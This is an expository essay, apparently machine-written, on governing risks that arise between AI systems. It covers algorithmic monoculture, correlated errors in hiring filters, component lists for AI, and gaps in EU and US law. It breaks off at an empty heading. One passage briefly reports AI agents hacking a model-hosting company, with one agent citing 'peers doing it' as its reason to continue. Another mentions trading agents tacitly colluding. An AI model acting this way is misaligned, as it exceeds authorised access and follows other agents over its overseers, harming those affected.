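# Governing what lies between AI systems: candidate instruments, the case for each and the obstacles

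## What lies between AI systems, and why rules for single systems miss it

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, company policies and public bodies that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. In most of it, a regulator checks one model, product or company at a time against a set of requirements. That is enough for many harms. For example, a chatbot that explains how to culture a pathogen is dangerous whether or not any other chatbot exists.

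Some harms can occur only when there are at least two AI systems or at least two companies. Bank regulators worry similarly about systemic risk, the risk that a whole system breaks down rather than one of its parts. They learned in the 1930s and again in 2008 that a bank can look sound on its own and still fail along with other banks. An ecosystem-level instrument is a rule, body or practice that targets relations of this kind among several AI systems or developers, rather than the properties of one.

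### Five relations

A developer is a company that trains models. Many developers produce base models, which are general models that they or others use to build more specific models and products. A deployer uses a model in a product or a decision. One company can do all of this, and the largest ones do.

AI systems can resemble each other enough to make the same mistake. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer about when a tax return is due might ask a rival company's chatbot, get the same wrong date and stop doubting it. The stakes are higher in finance. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe financial institutions whose models have similar training data or designs, so the institutions all move the same way under stress and make the market's swings worse.

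Systems can also share parts. A dentist's booking line, a shop's help desk and a homework tutor look unrelated to their users, but all three may run on the same base model, and if that model fails, so do they. The shared part may also be smaller than a model, such as a dataset or a software library.

An AI system can inherit traits from another through training, even if the two never run at the same time. For example, a furniture retailer might train a small, cheap model on thousands of answers from a large one, and the small model might pick up the large one's habit of promising refunds that the shop does not offer. If the large model's developer later corrects the fault, the retailer's model will still have it.

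Direct dealings arise mostly between agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools or dealing with other systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies the use of outside tools as the main difference between an agent and a plain language model, since an agent can send an email or make a payment itself. A family's shopping agent, for example, can haggle with a retailer's sales agent over a washing machine without anyone on either side reading the exchange. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) considers a larger case, in which agents trade electricity on a computer-controlled grid. These agents could herd, which makes prices swing, or tacitly collude, which keeps prices high without any agreement between them. The researchers built these scenarios from the literature, not from observing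 a working grid. But agents have also influenced one another in practice. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one of them gave "peers doing it" among its reasons to continue.

Rivalry between developers requires no technical link between their systems. For example, a developer that planned eight weeks of safety tests might cut them to three after a competitor announces a launch date. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for US lawmakers, describes this as a race to the bottom, in which competitive pressure leads developers to cut safety spending that gives them no market advantage.

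The relations overlap, since sharing a base model or training on another model's answers can make systems resemble each other. The relations still need separate names, because two systems with no known part in common can fail on the same cases, while two products on the same base model can behave quite differently once their deployers have adapted them. Neither a list of parts nor a test of similarity would therefore substitute for the other.

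### Three hiring filters

Suppose three employers dominate a town's job market, and each screens applications with a program from a different vendor. Each program wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. A thousand qualified people apply to all three employers.

If the filters' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another, the chance that all three wrongly reject the same person is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which is one person in the thousand. If the errors are identical, all three filters reject the same hundred people, and 10% of the town's qualified applicants cannot get a job with any of the three employers.

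| Out of 1,000 qualified applicants | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| No wrongful rejection | 729 | 900 |
| One wrongful rejection | 243 | 0 |
| Two wrongful rejections | 27 | 0 |
| Three wrongful rejections | 1 | 100 |
| Wrongful rejections by any one filter | 100 | 100 |
| Wrongful rejections by all filters together | 300 | 300 |

An auditor who examines any one filter finds 100 wrongful rejections in both columns. Auditing all three and adding up the results does not help, because the total is 300 either way. Identical filters also leave more people untouched, 900 against 729. The difference is in how the rejections are distributed among people, and only a record that follows the same applicants from one employer to the next would reveal it. An auditor who finds a wrongful rejection rate of 10% in each of three separate audits can conclude only that between zero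 and 10% of people have nowhere left to apply.

Errors need not be identical for this to matter. Suppose the three filters share a single verdict on one applicant in five, picked at random, and judge the rest independently. Each filter's error rate is still 10%, but about 21 applicants in a thousand are now shut out everywhere, about twenty times as many as if the filters were fully independent. Now suppose all three filters are identical and one employer switches to an unrelated but equally inaccurate filter. The number shut out everywhere drops from 100 in a thousand to 10, yet an audit of the new filter would show no improvement over the old one.

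The example is deliberately simple. Real applicants can try more than three employers, some of whom read applications themselves, and real filters are unlikely to be fully independent, since some applications are hard for any reader to judge. When every decision-maker in a market rejects the same person, researchers call it systemic exclusion. It becomes likely under algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on one algorithm or on algorithms that behave alike. Researchers have also developed a formal theory of algorithmic monoculture.

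### To whom the law gives duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 assigns duties by role. Article 3 defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (roughly, a base model) and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority for anything but private purposes. Agents have no legal category of their own. Nannini and colleagues point out that when a company builds an agent on someone else's model, the law treats the model and the system separately, and the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer each have their own obligations.

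Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis. Recruitment software counts as high-risk. Once those duties apply, each vendor in the town must manage the risks of its own filter and provide for human oversight of it, and each employer has duties as a deployer. All six companies could comply in full whether one person or a hundred were shut out everywhere. The Act goes slightly further in its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. But this still concerns only what might happen to a vendor's own product, and it doesn't cover three filters that never interact and that everyone uses exactly as intended.

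The Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense from banking, and its rules on such risk leave the gap open. It defines the term as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the chain from model to user. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues explain that the Act presumes a model has these capabilities when its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. The resulting duties fall on that model's provider.

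The preamble goes somewhat further. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page mentions the effects of interaction, models that train other models, and a single event that starts a chain reaction across a whole city or field of activity. But it presents every danger it lists as something that a model might cause. According to the Commission's *Recital 111* page, the number of a model's users counts towards its designation as a systemic risk, so one model's popularity matters, but its similarity to another model does not.

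Rules for single systems handle the risks they cover reasonably well. Under the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, every provider must assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as follows: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. An evaluator can test a single model for much of this. Signatories of the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also accept that their assessments should consider other software into which someone may integrate the model, where they can reasonably foresee it. But the chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and a provider can hardly assess on its own how closely its model resembles a competitor's.

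Hacker and colleagues think the definition is too narrow. They ask why large-scale discrimination should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models, since many less advanced ones can produce it. They also object that decades of financial research locate the danger in interactions rather than components. They prefer the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess their effects on fundamental rights and elections, among other things. That law covers a broader range of harms, but its duties also apply to one platform at a time.

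American state laws also hold each developer responsible only for its own conduct. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which became law in September and December 2025, require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties for those who do not. According to LawAI, the two laws are becoming a de facto national standard for catastrophic risk. If a developer shortens its tests because a rival is about to launch, it may have to explain its own tests, but the rival has done nothing that these duties cover.

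An underlying problem is who could hold the duty. Courts and regulators need an identifiable defendant, as LawAI notes, and some AI harms are so diffuse that no single defendant is responsible. Liability law commonly holds responsible whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. In the town of three filters, that test gives no clear result. None of the employers did anything that would have been wrong if the others had not existed. Any one of them could have cut the number of people shut out by nine-tenths by choosing differently, but it would have needed its competitors' error records to know this.

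Examining a model's surroundings as well as the model does not solve this by itself. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, argued that the AI Act pays too little attention to the institutions that use AI, and cited a hiring tool that ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges. A regulator who followed this advice by examining each employer's incentives and oversight might well catch that tool, but could still approve three hiring filters that all reject the same hundred people.

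A more recent criticism comes from *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, June 2026), a paper by researchers at the developer Google DeepMind and at the Centre for the Governance of AI. It examines model-level governance, its term for measures that depend on a model's capability profile, such as tests for dangerous capabilities before release. These measures work as long as the developer can find out in advance what people will be able to do with the model. Most of the paper concerns capabilities that appear later, when someone gives the model more computing time, better surrounding software or access to restricted data. A shorter passage deals with "diffusion effects", the aggregate results of wide deployment. Its examples are monoculture, where the subtle flaws of a dominant model turn up everywhere, and cascading failures among agents in connected systems such as financial markets.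 The paper claims that nobody can predict such effects at the level of the model, and that evaluators who test a model in isolation cannot assess collusion or conflict between agents.

That argument has no measurements behind it, and the researchers admit that even a baseline of the present situation is difficult to establish for diffusion effects. For resemblance, at least, the arithmetic of the filters supports the argument. The paper contains little information about how often such harms occur.

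### The case for single-system rules

Lawmakers have good reasons to start with single systems. A company has an address, assets and records that a court can demand. An inspector can test its model and repeat the test after a repair. LawAI advises legislators to ask early whether anyone can observe compliance, and notes that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. It adds that regulation is easier in a concentrated industry, where there are few firms to watch. When three unconnected employers all turn away the same hundred people, an inspector has no obvious company to visit and no single product to test.

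Improving individual systems also tends to improve the whole. Halving each filter's error rate to 5% cuts the share of people shut out by identical filters from 100 in a thousand to 50. If the filters' errors are independent, the share shut out falls from one in a thousand to one in eight thousand. When many products share a base model, its developer may also be able to fix a fault for all of them at once, an advantage that critics of monoculture can overlook.

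The tendency has exceptions. Großmann argues that alignment, the property of acting in line with human intentions or values, does not compose, meaning that a group of aligned systems may behave badly as a group. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues, who compared single agents with organisations of several agents, using models whose developer had trained them to follow one set of written ethical principles. The organisations met their business goals more effectively but did worse on the ethical criteria. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing the order in which agents interact can substantially alter what the group decides, even with the same models and instructions. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites established that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. A defender of single-system rules can therefore answer that better agents would have made better groups,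 and this evidence does not refute that. The answer is weaker for the filters, because as long as each makes some mistakes, the number of people shut out depends on how the mistakes coincide, which no test of one filter measures.

Goemans and colleagues address the practical objection that alternatives to model-level rules are premature or unworkable and would spread scarce regulators across a patchwork of schemes. They reply that the existing rules should stay, but that it would be imprudent to wait for them to fail before preparing anything else. This is sensible, but it would justify preparing almost any instrument. Whether a particular one is worth preparing depends on what it observes or changes, who would run it, what evidence supports it, and what law or interest blocks it.

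In the town of three filters, an instrument would need data on the same applicants' results at all three employers. No employer could run it alone, so a public body or a third party that all three trusted would have to do it. Its backers would need evidence that the filters wrongly judge the same applicants more often than chance and the difficulty of the applications would explain. They would also have to deal with data protection law, since the records describe named people, and with vendors who would rather not have their errors compared.

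## The argument against everyone using the same algorithm, from 2003

The worry about many people depending on one program began in computer security. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft's Windows was a danger in itself, on top of any faults in its code. In 2002, Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software (roughly, the software that runs home computers) sold in the United States. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread fast because the next computer was usually much like the last. The paper called this cascade failure. Spare equipment protects against random faults, but a second Windows computer is no protection against a worm that has already infected the first. The paper recommended diversity, as farmers do when they grow more than one crop, and urged governments to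 break the monoculture.

Peter Gutmann, who co-wrote the paper with Geer, objected to everyone using the same software, and was quoted in the NZ Herald as saying there would be the same problem if everyone used Linux, a free rival to Windows. But the paper was easy to read as an attack on Microsoft, because its publisher was a trade association that had warned against software monopolies during the antitrust case against the company. Geer lost his job at the consultancy @Stake after co-writing the paper, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

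The crop analogy applies to hiring in one respect. If a hundred employers use the same filter, an applicant it wrongly rejects has no more chances than with one employer, just as a worm that can infect one of a hundred identical computers can infect them all. The analogy fails in other respects. A worm needs an attacker and has to spread, but a filter's mistake is already in every copy and does harm in ordinary use. Software makers also have a remedy that farmers lack. In March 2006 Microsoft announced that it would add code-scrambling to Windows Vista, so that copies would differ enough to resist worms and viruses. Geer took this as vindication, though it also meant that customers could get some diversity without changing supplier. Scrambling would not help job applicants, because scrambled copies of a hiring filter would still reject the same people.

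### Two firms and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, asked whether a shared algorithm could do harm without an attack or sudden shock, even when it was more accurate than the judgements it replaced. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

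An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Of three applicants, Ana is strong and the other two are equally weak. A firm's own evaluator ranks Ana first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%.

If both firms use their own evaluators, the firm that hires first gets Ana 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's evaluator ranks her above the one weak applicant still available 70% of the time. That 70% is the 60% of cases where it ranks her first, plus half of the 20% where it ranks her second, because there is an even chance that the first firm has already hired the person ranked above her. The second firm therefore hires her 28% of the time (0.4 × 0.7). Since each firm is equally likely to go first, each has a 44% chance of hiring her.

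If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires first gets Ana 70% of the time. When it misses her, the other firm uses the same mistaken ranking and gets her only if she is second on it, which happens in 15% of all cases. Each firm's overall chance of hiring her is 42.5%.

| A firm's chance of hiring Ana | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 44% | 40.5% |
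| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it and end up at 42.5%, below the 44% they had before it existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

At least with these numbers, the firms lose by acting sensibly only in a narrow range, when the algorithm ranks Ana first between about 67% and 76% of the time (assuming its misses always divide evenly between second and third place). Below that range, a firm whose rival had adopted the algorithm would do better to keep its own evaluator. Above it, the two firms would be better off sharing the algorithm than both relying on their own evaluators.

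Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a general version under two conditions. The first, which they call a preference for the first position, is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list is better on average than the runner-up on that list. The second, a preference for weaker competition, is that the firm hiring later does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though they would do better overall if both used human evaluators.

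These conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. They also hold for three candidates when the errors in their scores follow a bell curve. But under another standard model, Plackett–Luce, firms do equally well whether they share a ranking or use separate ones of equal accuracy. And in one simulated case with fifteen candidates, a firm did better by using its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one. So the result shows that the loss can happen, but whether it does in a given market depends on the kinds of errors evaluators there make.

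The paper's two numerical examples show small losses. In the two-firm example, the average quality of hires was about 4% lower with the shared algorithm than with human evaluators. In the three-firm example, each firm's expected gain was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. But the loss can be much larger. If some hires cost more in wages than they produce, there are cases in which the best arrangement yields an overall gain while the shared algorithm yields an overall loss. In the Mallows model the damage can be arbitrarily large, because the errors don't depend on how far apart the candidates are in quality. Kleinberg and Raghavan advise caution about that result, since real evaluators may not err in this way.

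In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) limited how bad the outcome can get when no hire leaves a firm worse off, for any number of firms and sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) They proved that the best possible choice of sources yields at most twice the total value of an equilibrium, a situation in which no firm would gain if it alone switched sources. Their proof splits the people hired under the best arrangement into two sets. Some would already have gone to an earlier firm in the equilibrium, so the equilibrium includes their value too. The rest would still have been available to a firm that switched to its source from the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the equilibrium must be worth at least as much as this second set. One of the two sets holds at least half the value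 of the best arrangement, so the equilibrium is worth at least half as much as the best arrangement.

The proof also assumes that every source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If sources are badly biased, there is no limit to the loss. Even when the bound holds, half the value can disappear. The loss is also measured against the best use of the sources that firms still have, so if every firm has dismissed its own evaluators, it leaves out what they would have noticed.

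### Rejected by everyone

Applicants can be harmed as well as employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells the story of Kyle Behm, from a 2016 book by Cathy O'Neil. Behm was rejected by one firm after another and eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have picked up on his mental health condition and marked him down for it. In 2022 Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman based a philosophical case against what they called algorithmic leviathans mainly on this kind of systemic exclusion. They thought it objectionable even when the people excluded do not belong to any one race, sex or other recognised group. They proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending.

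*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to measure this. It divides the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means failures coincide as often as chance predicts. In the town with three hiring filters, identical filters give a ratio of 10% / 0.1%, or 100. If the filters share a verdict on one applicant in five, the ratio is about 21.

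Dividing is meant to separate coinciding errors from plain inaccuracy, so that an accurate market does not look harmless merely because few people fail in it. But halving the error rate of the three identical filters halves the number of people shut out while raising the ratio from 100 to 400. A regulator who tracked only the ratio would conclude that the problem had become four times worse.

Bommasani and colleagues used the measure to test whether shared parts cause shared failures. On loan records and US census data, they trained groups of models either on the same examples or on separate samples from the same source. Error rates were nearly the same either way, but the models trained on the same examples generally, though not always, failed the same people more often. Each model in a group predicted something different, such as whether a person had a job or health insurance, so the test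 only partly resembled three employers judging one application.

The effect of sharing a base model was less clear. The researchers built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Systems built on CLIP, a general image model, failed together less than systems trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspect that the systems trained from scratch had all learned the quirks of the same set of photographs, while CLIP's much broader training protected against this. So a regulator generally can't infer how similar two products' errors are from the fact that they share a base model.

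### Commercial systems from 2020 to 2022

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, used an existing audit of nine commercial services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu. Three services recognised spoken commands, three read emotions from faces and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. The audit had run them on eleven standard datasets each year from 2020 to 2022, so the researchers could see which items all three services for a task got wrong.

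In all eleven datasets, this happened more often than it would if the errors were independent. The table shows four of the datasets. The expected rates come from multiplying the three error rates together.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, expected | All three wrong, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | about 5 |
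| RAFDB (faces) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | about 4 |
| YELP (text) | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.23% | 2.1% | about 9 |
| AMNIST (speech) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | about 200 |

AMNIST has by far the highest ratio, but all three services failed on only about 60 of its 30,000 recordings. In DIGIT, all three failed on more than one recording in eight. Anyone using the ratio also needs the number of these shared failures.

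Toups and colleagues also checked who benefits when a service improves. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service cut its errors on a set of 12,000 reviews by 303. It corrected its errors on 78 reviews that both its competitors also got wrong, but made new errors on 78 others that they got wrong, so the number of reviews that all three services got wrong did not change. Across all the improvements in the study, about 10% of the gain went to items that every other service had failed, although such items made up 27% of those open to improvement. Improvements to individual services therefore helped the worst-served users less than one would hope.

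This does not prove that the services failed together because they had something in common, since some items are just hard. Three systems that share no data, code or design may all get a mumbled word wrong. The researchers chose independence as their null model, the statistical account of how often separate systems would agree, because difficulty depends on who is looking. An image that confuses a model, for example, may be easy for a person. The researchers also found that difficulty alone could reproduce their results if about a quarter of the items were about three and a half times as hard as average, but they considered this rather extreme.

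It matters a good deal for the town of three filters. Suppose a quarter of applications are that hard, so that each filter wrongly rejects 35% of them and under 2% of the rest. The filters share no components, and their errors are independent for applications of the same difficulty. Each filter still has an error rate of 10%, but about 11 applicants in a thousand are shut out everywhere. The ratio is therefore 11 without any monoculture, and breaking up a dominant vendor would not help those applicants.

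The study's evidence is mixed. Ten people had labelled each image in one of the face datasets, and the more they disagreed, the more often all three services failed. Yet all three also failed on some images that nearly all the labellers agreed about. In a separate test on 656 pictures of skin lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, two models were right or wrong together more often than expected by chance, and two dermatologists were by a wider margin. On pictures that both dermatologists had judged correctly, the models' errors coincided about as often as they would if they were independent. Replacing people with algorithms does not always make decisions more uniform, since the people's decisions may have been more alike to begin with.

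The skin test found one pattern in the models that an audit of average accuracy would have missed. For the darkest skin tones, the rate at which both models failed was 8.2% above what would be expected if their failures were independent, and for the lightest it was 1.5% below. The dermatologists showed no significant difference of this kind.

### When the number of places is fixed

Another reply is that employers' decisions are correlated, but that this may not harm applicants. If a town has 500 jobs and 1,000 applicants, 500 people will go without a job, whatever software the employers use. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models this with many firms and applicants who prefer some firms to others. Each firm makes an offer to everyone who scores above a cutoff, and the cutoffs settle where the jobs are exactly filled.

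With one shared score, an applicant above the cutoff at one firm is above it at all of them, so every applicant who gets a job gets her first choice. With independent scores, an applicant needs to clear the cutoff at only one firm to get a job. Because this is true for everyone, the cutoffs rise, and many successful applicants settle for a firm lower on their list. On average, applicants get employers they like better under monoculture.

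Employers do worse when they all use the same algorithm. If many firms score applicants independently, a strong applicant is almost certain to get a high score somewhere, while a weak one would need an unusually large error in her favour. As the number of firms grows, the people hired become almost exactly the best ones, even though each firm's judgement is poor. This result requires very large errors to be rare. Hedden and Raghavan point to later work by Peng and Garg in which large errors are common and independent scoring becomes no better than picking at random.

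Whether employers share an algorithm or judge independently therefore affects who goes without a job, but not how many people do. A strong applicant who mainly wants some job should prefer independent judgements, which almost guarantee her one. A weaker applicant has better odds under monoculture, where a single error in her favour is enough to get her hired. Peng and Garg also found that independent judgements favour people who send many applications. In US college admissions, applicants who sent fifteen or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

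This reply works where one person's success takes a place that another could have had. It does not apply to the speech services, because understanding one accent does not stop a phone from understanding another. The same is true of diagnosis and face unlock. In those cases, the number of people whom every system fails can rise or fall, and reducing it does not take a place from anyone.

### What the critics concede

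Hedden and Raghavan take the point about fixed places further. Their change of emphasis carries some weight because Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 result. They note that even when firms share a ranking, an applicant rejected by one firm need not be rejected by all, since the runner-up at one firm is the favourite at the next. They also doubt that monoculture is more likely to shut out a whole race or sex. It will if every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, but independent algorithms can also leave a group jobless even if none of them ranks it last. A single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find, since there is only one ranking to inspect.

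Creel has a narrower argument about screening, in which software decides whose application a person will read. In the town with three filters, 999 of every thousand qualified applicants get past at least one filter if the filters are independent, but only 900 do if they are identical. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing a screen does little for someone who still doesn't get a job. That is fair as far as the total number of jobs goes, but identical filters wrongly reject 99 more people, who then cannot be hired however well they would have interviewed. For jobs, then, the remaining objection is mainly about who is excluded.

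One objection to monoculture is that it may keep the same people out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm takes account of new qualifications and recent performance, so its rankings change. This reply is weaker than the rest of their case. Behm's problem was apparently an algorithm that responded to a lasting condition, and no theoretical model can show whether the algorithms on sale are decent in this sense. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their discussion is theoretical, and call for studies of markets that have moved towards or away from monoculture.

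They take the loss of information more seriously. Independent evaluators pick up different information, so a group of them can have more than any single algorithm. Independent evaluators also explore more. If a shared algorithm underrates an unusual candidate, nobody hires her and nobody discovers the mistake, whereas a firm using a different algorithm might hire her. One simulation had 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, and firms saw how every hire turned out. Firms that began with separate information made better hires than firms that began with the same information, and their hiring also produced a more accurate picture of who the best candidates were.

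Hedden and Raghavan answer their own objection with an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the judgements of many. In simulated markets of 1,000 candidates, an ensemble that averaged all the firms' scores chose the best people, independent firms did slightly worse, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse still. In the simulation of repeated hiring, pooling the firms' initial information also led to much better hires than leaving it dispersed. An ensemble would in theory remove most of the case against monoculture, but someone would have to collect every employer's separate judgement of every candidate, and keep paying for judgements that no employer used on its own. Hedden and Raghavan admit that this may not be feasible. They also expect competition to help, because a firm that finds good people whom the common algorithm overlooks will profit from it, though this depends on firms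 being able to afford a second source of information.

### What an instrument would have to know

A general ban on shared algorithms would be a poor rule, as Ana's case shows. With the 70% algorithm, a ban would slightly raise the chance that at least one firm hires her, from 85% if both use it to 88% if neither does. With an algorithm that ranked her first 80% of the time, a ban would lower that chance from 90% to 88%. In both cases, the best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its own evaluator, which gives 91% with the first algorithm and 94% with the second. That gain comes entirely from the evaluator's independent judgment. If the evaluator had learned the job from the same past decisions as the algorithm, most of the gain would disappear and the firm would be left with a less accurate ranking.

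A diversity requirement, or a limit on one vendor's share of a market, could fail in the same way. If three vendors replace one but train on the same records, they may still reject much the same people, and the larger number of vendors would not help applicants.

Anyone who wants to reduce correlation therefore has to measure it first, against a baseline that accounts for both the difficulty of the cases and each system's error rate. Researchers have since attempted this for language models. The measure of success also depends on whether the number of places is fixed. In a job market it is who gets hired, while in speech recognition it is how many people's speech no product can recognize.

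## Lists of shared components, from 2021

Finding out whether two companies' systems fail on the same cases requires results from both companies. Finding out whether the systems share a component is much easier if their makers have recorded the components, for example in a software bill of materials. This is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, including the components inside those components.

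Most programs consist largely of code that other people wrote. When researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging library, in December 2021, many companies did not know which of their programs contained the library and had to check them. A company that had a list of each program's components could have searched the lists instead.

The US government had already begun to promote such lists. Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed in May 2021, told the Commerce Department to define their minimum contents, and the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, did so in July. The order also called for companies that sell software to federal agencies to supply a list, but the White House budget office let each agency decide whether to ask for one. Some programmes do include such a request. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for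 Government Contractors* (2025), companies that want work on Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, will have to document components throughout their supply chains.

In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from thirteen other countries replaced the NTIA's document. Under CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the entry for each component gives its name, version, producer, licence and identifiers, its relationship to the rest of the program, and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file). Every new release needs a new list. If any information is missing, the list's author should state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. A buyer who hears of a flaw in a library that isn't on the list should then be able to conclude that the flaw doesn't affect the product.

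In 2023, researchers at Stanford University applied a similar idea to AI with Ecosystem Graphs, a public map of datasets, models and applications and the dependencies between them. That March, it covered 262 items from 63 organisations, with 356 dependencies. The map could show which models many products relied on, but the researchers had to use information companies had made public, so a company that had built on someone else's model without disclosing it would not appear as a dependant.

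### The G7's fifty fields

An AI bill of materials lists a system's models and datasets as well as its software, and the company that builds the system writes it. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in which CISA works with its counterparts in the other G7 countries, published the minimum contents of such a list, with 50 fields in seven groups.

| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| The list itself (10) | Author, author's signature, version, timestamp, name and version of the data format, name and version of the tool that made the list, stage of development at which the author made it, relationships between components |
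| The whole system (9) | Name, components, producer, version, timestamp, data flow, data usage, input and output properties, intended application |
| Models (13) | Name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, description, hash value, hash algorithm, properties, input and output properties, training properties, licence, external references |
| Datasets (10) | Name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, software and datasets it depends on, licence |
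| Infrastructure (2) | Software, hardware |
| Security (4) | Controls, compliance with standards, policy information, links to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance (2) | Security metrics, operational performance |

A model's lineage, meaning the models from which its producer derived it, is the most useful item for tracing a flaw. The guidance places lineage in the model's description, next to capabilities and limitations, rather than in a field of its own. The general field for relationships can also record that one component derives from another.

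In *Driving AI Transparency*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) doubt that these fields can serve as a minimum. Allan Friedman led the federal government's work on software lists for years, so he knows the practice well but also has a stake in it. They object that the G7 made the fields optional. This objection is weak, since CISA's minimum for software creates no legal requirement either, and a voluntary document can still define what a complete list contains. Their objection that some fields are too vague is stronger. One company could describe its "security controls" in a line and another in fifty pages, and no program could compare the two.

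Friedman and Leiserson would start with eighteen fields in addition to the full software list. Nine describe each dataset and nine describe each model, including its lineage. They would leave the origin, lineage and processing history of datasets until later, because companies cannot yet record these consistently.

### A flaw that reaches a hospital

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights (the numbers that training produced) and run or alter the model. One company trains it further on medical notes and renames it. A second company uses the medical model in a tool that summarises patients' records. A third builds that tool into its records software, which a hospital buys. A year later, researchers discover that the original model sometimes changes micrograms to milligrams when it summarises a long text, which multiplies a dose by a thousand.

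Without lists, the developer can publish a warning but doesn't know who needs it. The hospital's safety officer may read the warning, but the model's name appears nowhere in her contracts. She has to ask the records company, which asks the tool's maker, which asks the medical company. If each takes a week to answer, doctors keep reading the summaries for three weeks. If one doesn't answer, she can't find out whether the product contains the model. She also has to do this for every other product that might contain it.

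With lists of components, a program at the hospital can search for the flawed model's identifier. It finds that the records software contains the summarising tool, which contains a medical model derived from the flawed one. The hospital can switch off the summaries the same afternoon or have staff check each dose against the original notes.

The search works only if the medical company recorded which model it started from. A hash can identify exact copies of a model but not models made by training it further, because training changes the weights and any change to a file produces a completely different hash. The hospital also needs access to every list up the chain. CISA lets a supplier link to another company's list instead of copying it, provided the recipient can access that list too.

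A supplier whose product matches still needs to test it, because further training may have removed the dosing error or made it worse. In an experiment with celebrity photographs, Bommasani and colleagues found that a shared base model can be a poor predictor of shared errors. After testing, the supplier can issue a machine-readable security advisory stating whether the flaw affects its product, so that hospitals with an unaffected version don't switch it off.

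Ruling a product out is harder for the hospital. It can conclude that a program doesn't contain a software library if the library is missing from a complete list, but it can't conclude that a model is absent from a product's lineage if the supplier left the lineage blank. CISA's distinction between unknown and withheld information therefore matters in practice, because a hospital that sees "withheld" knows it can ask the supplier for the information.

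### Parts that change without a new release

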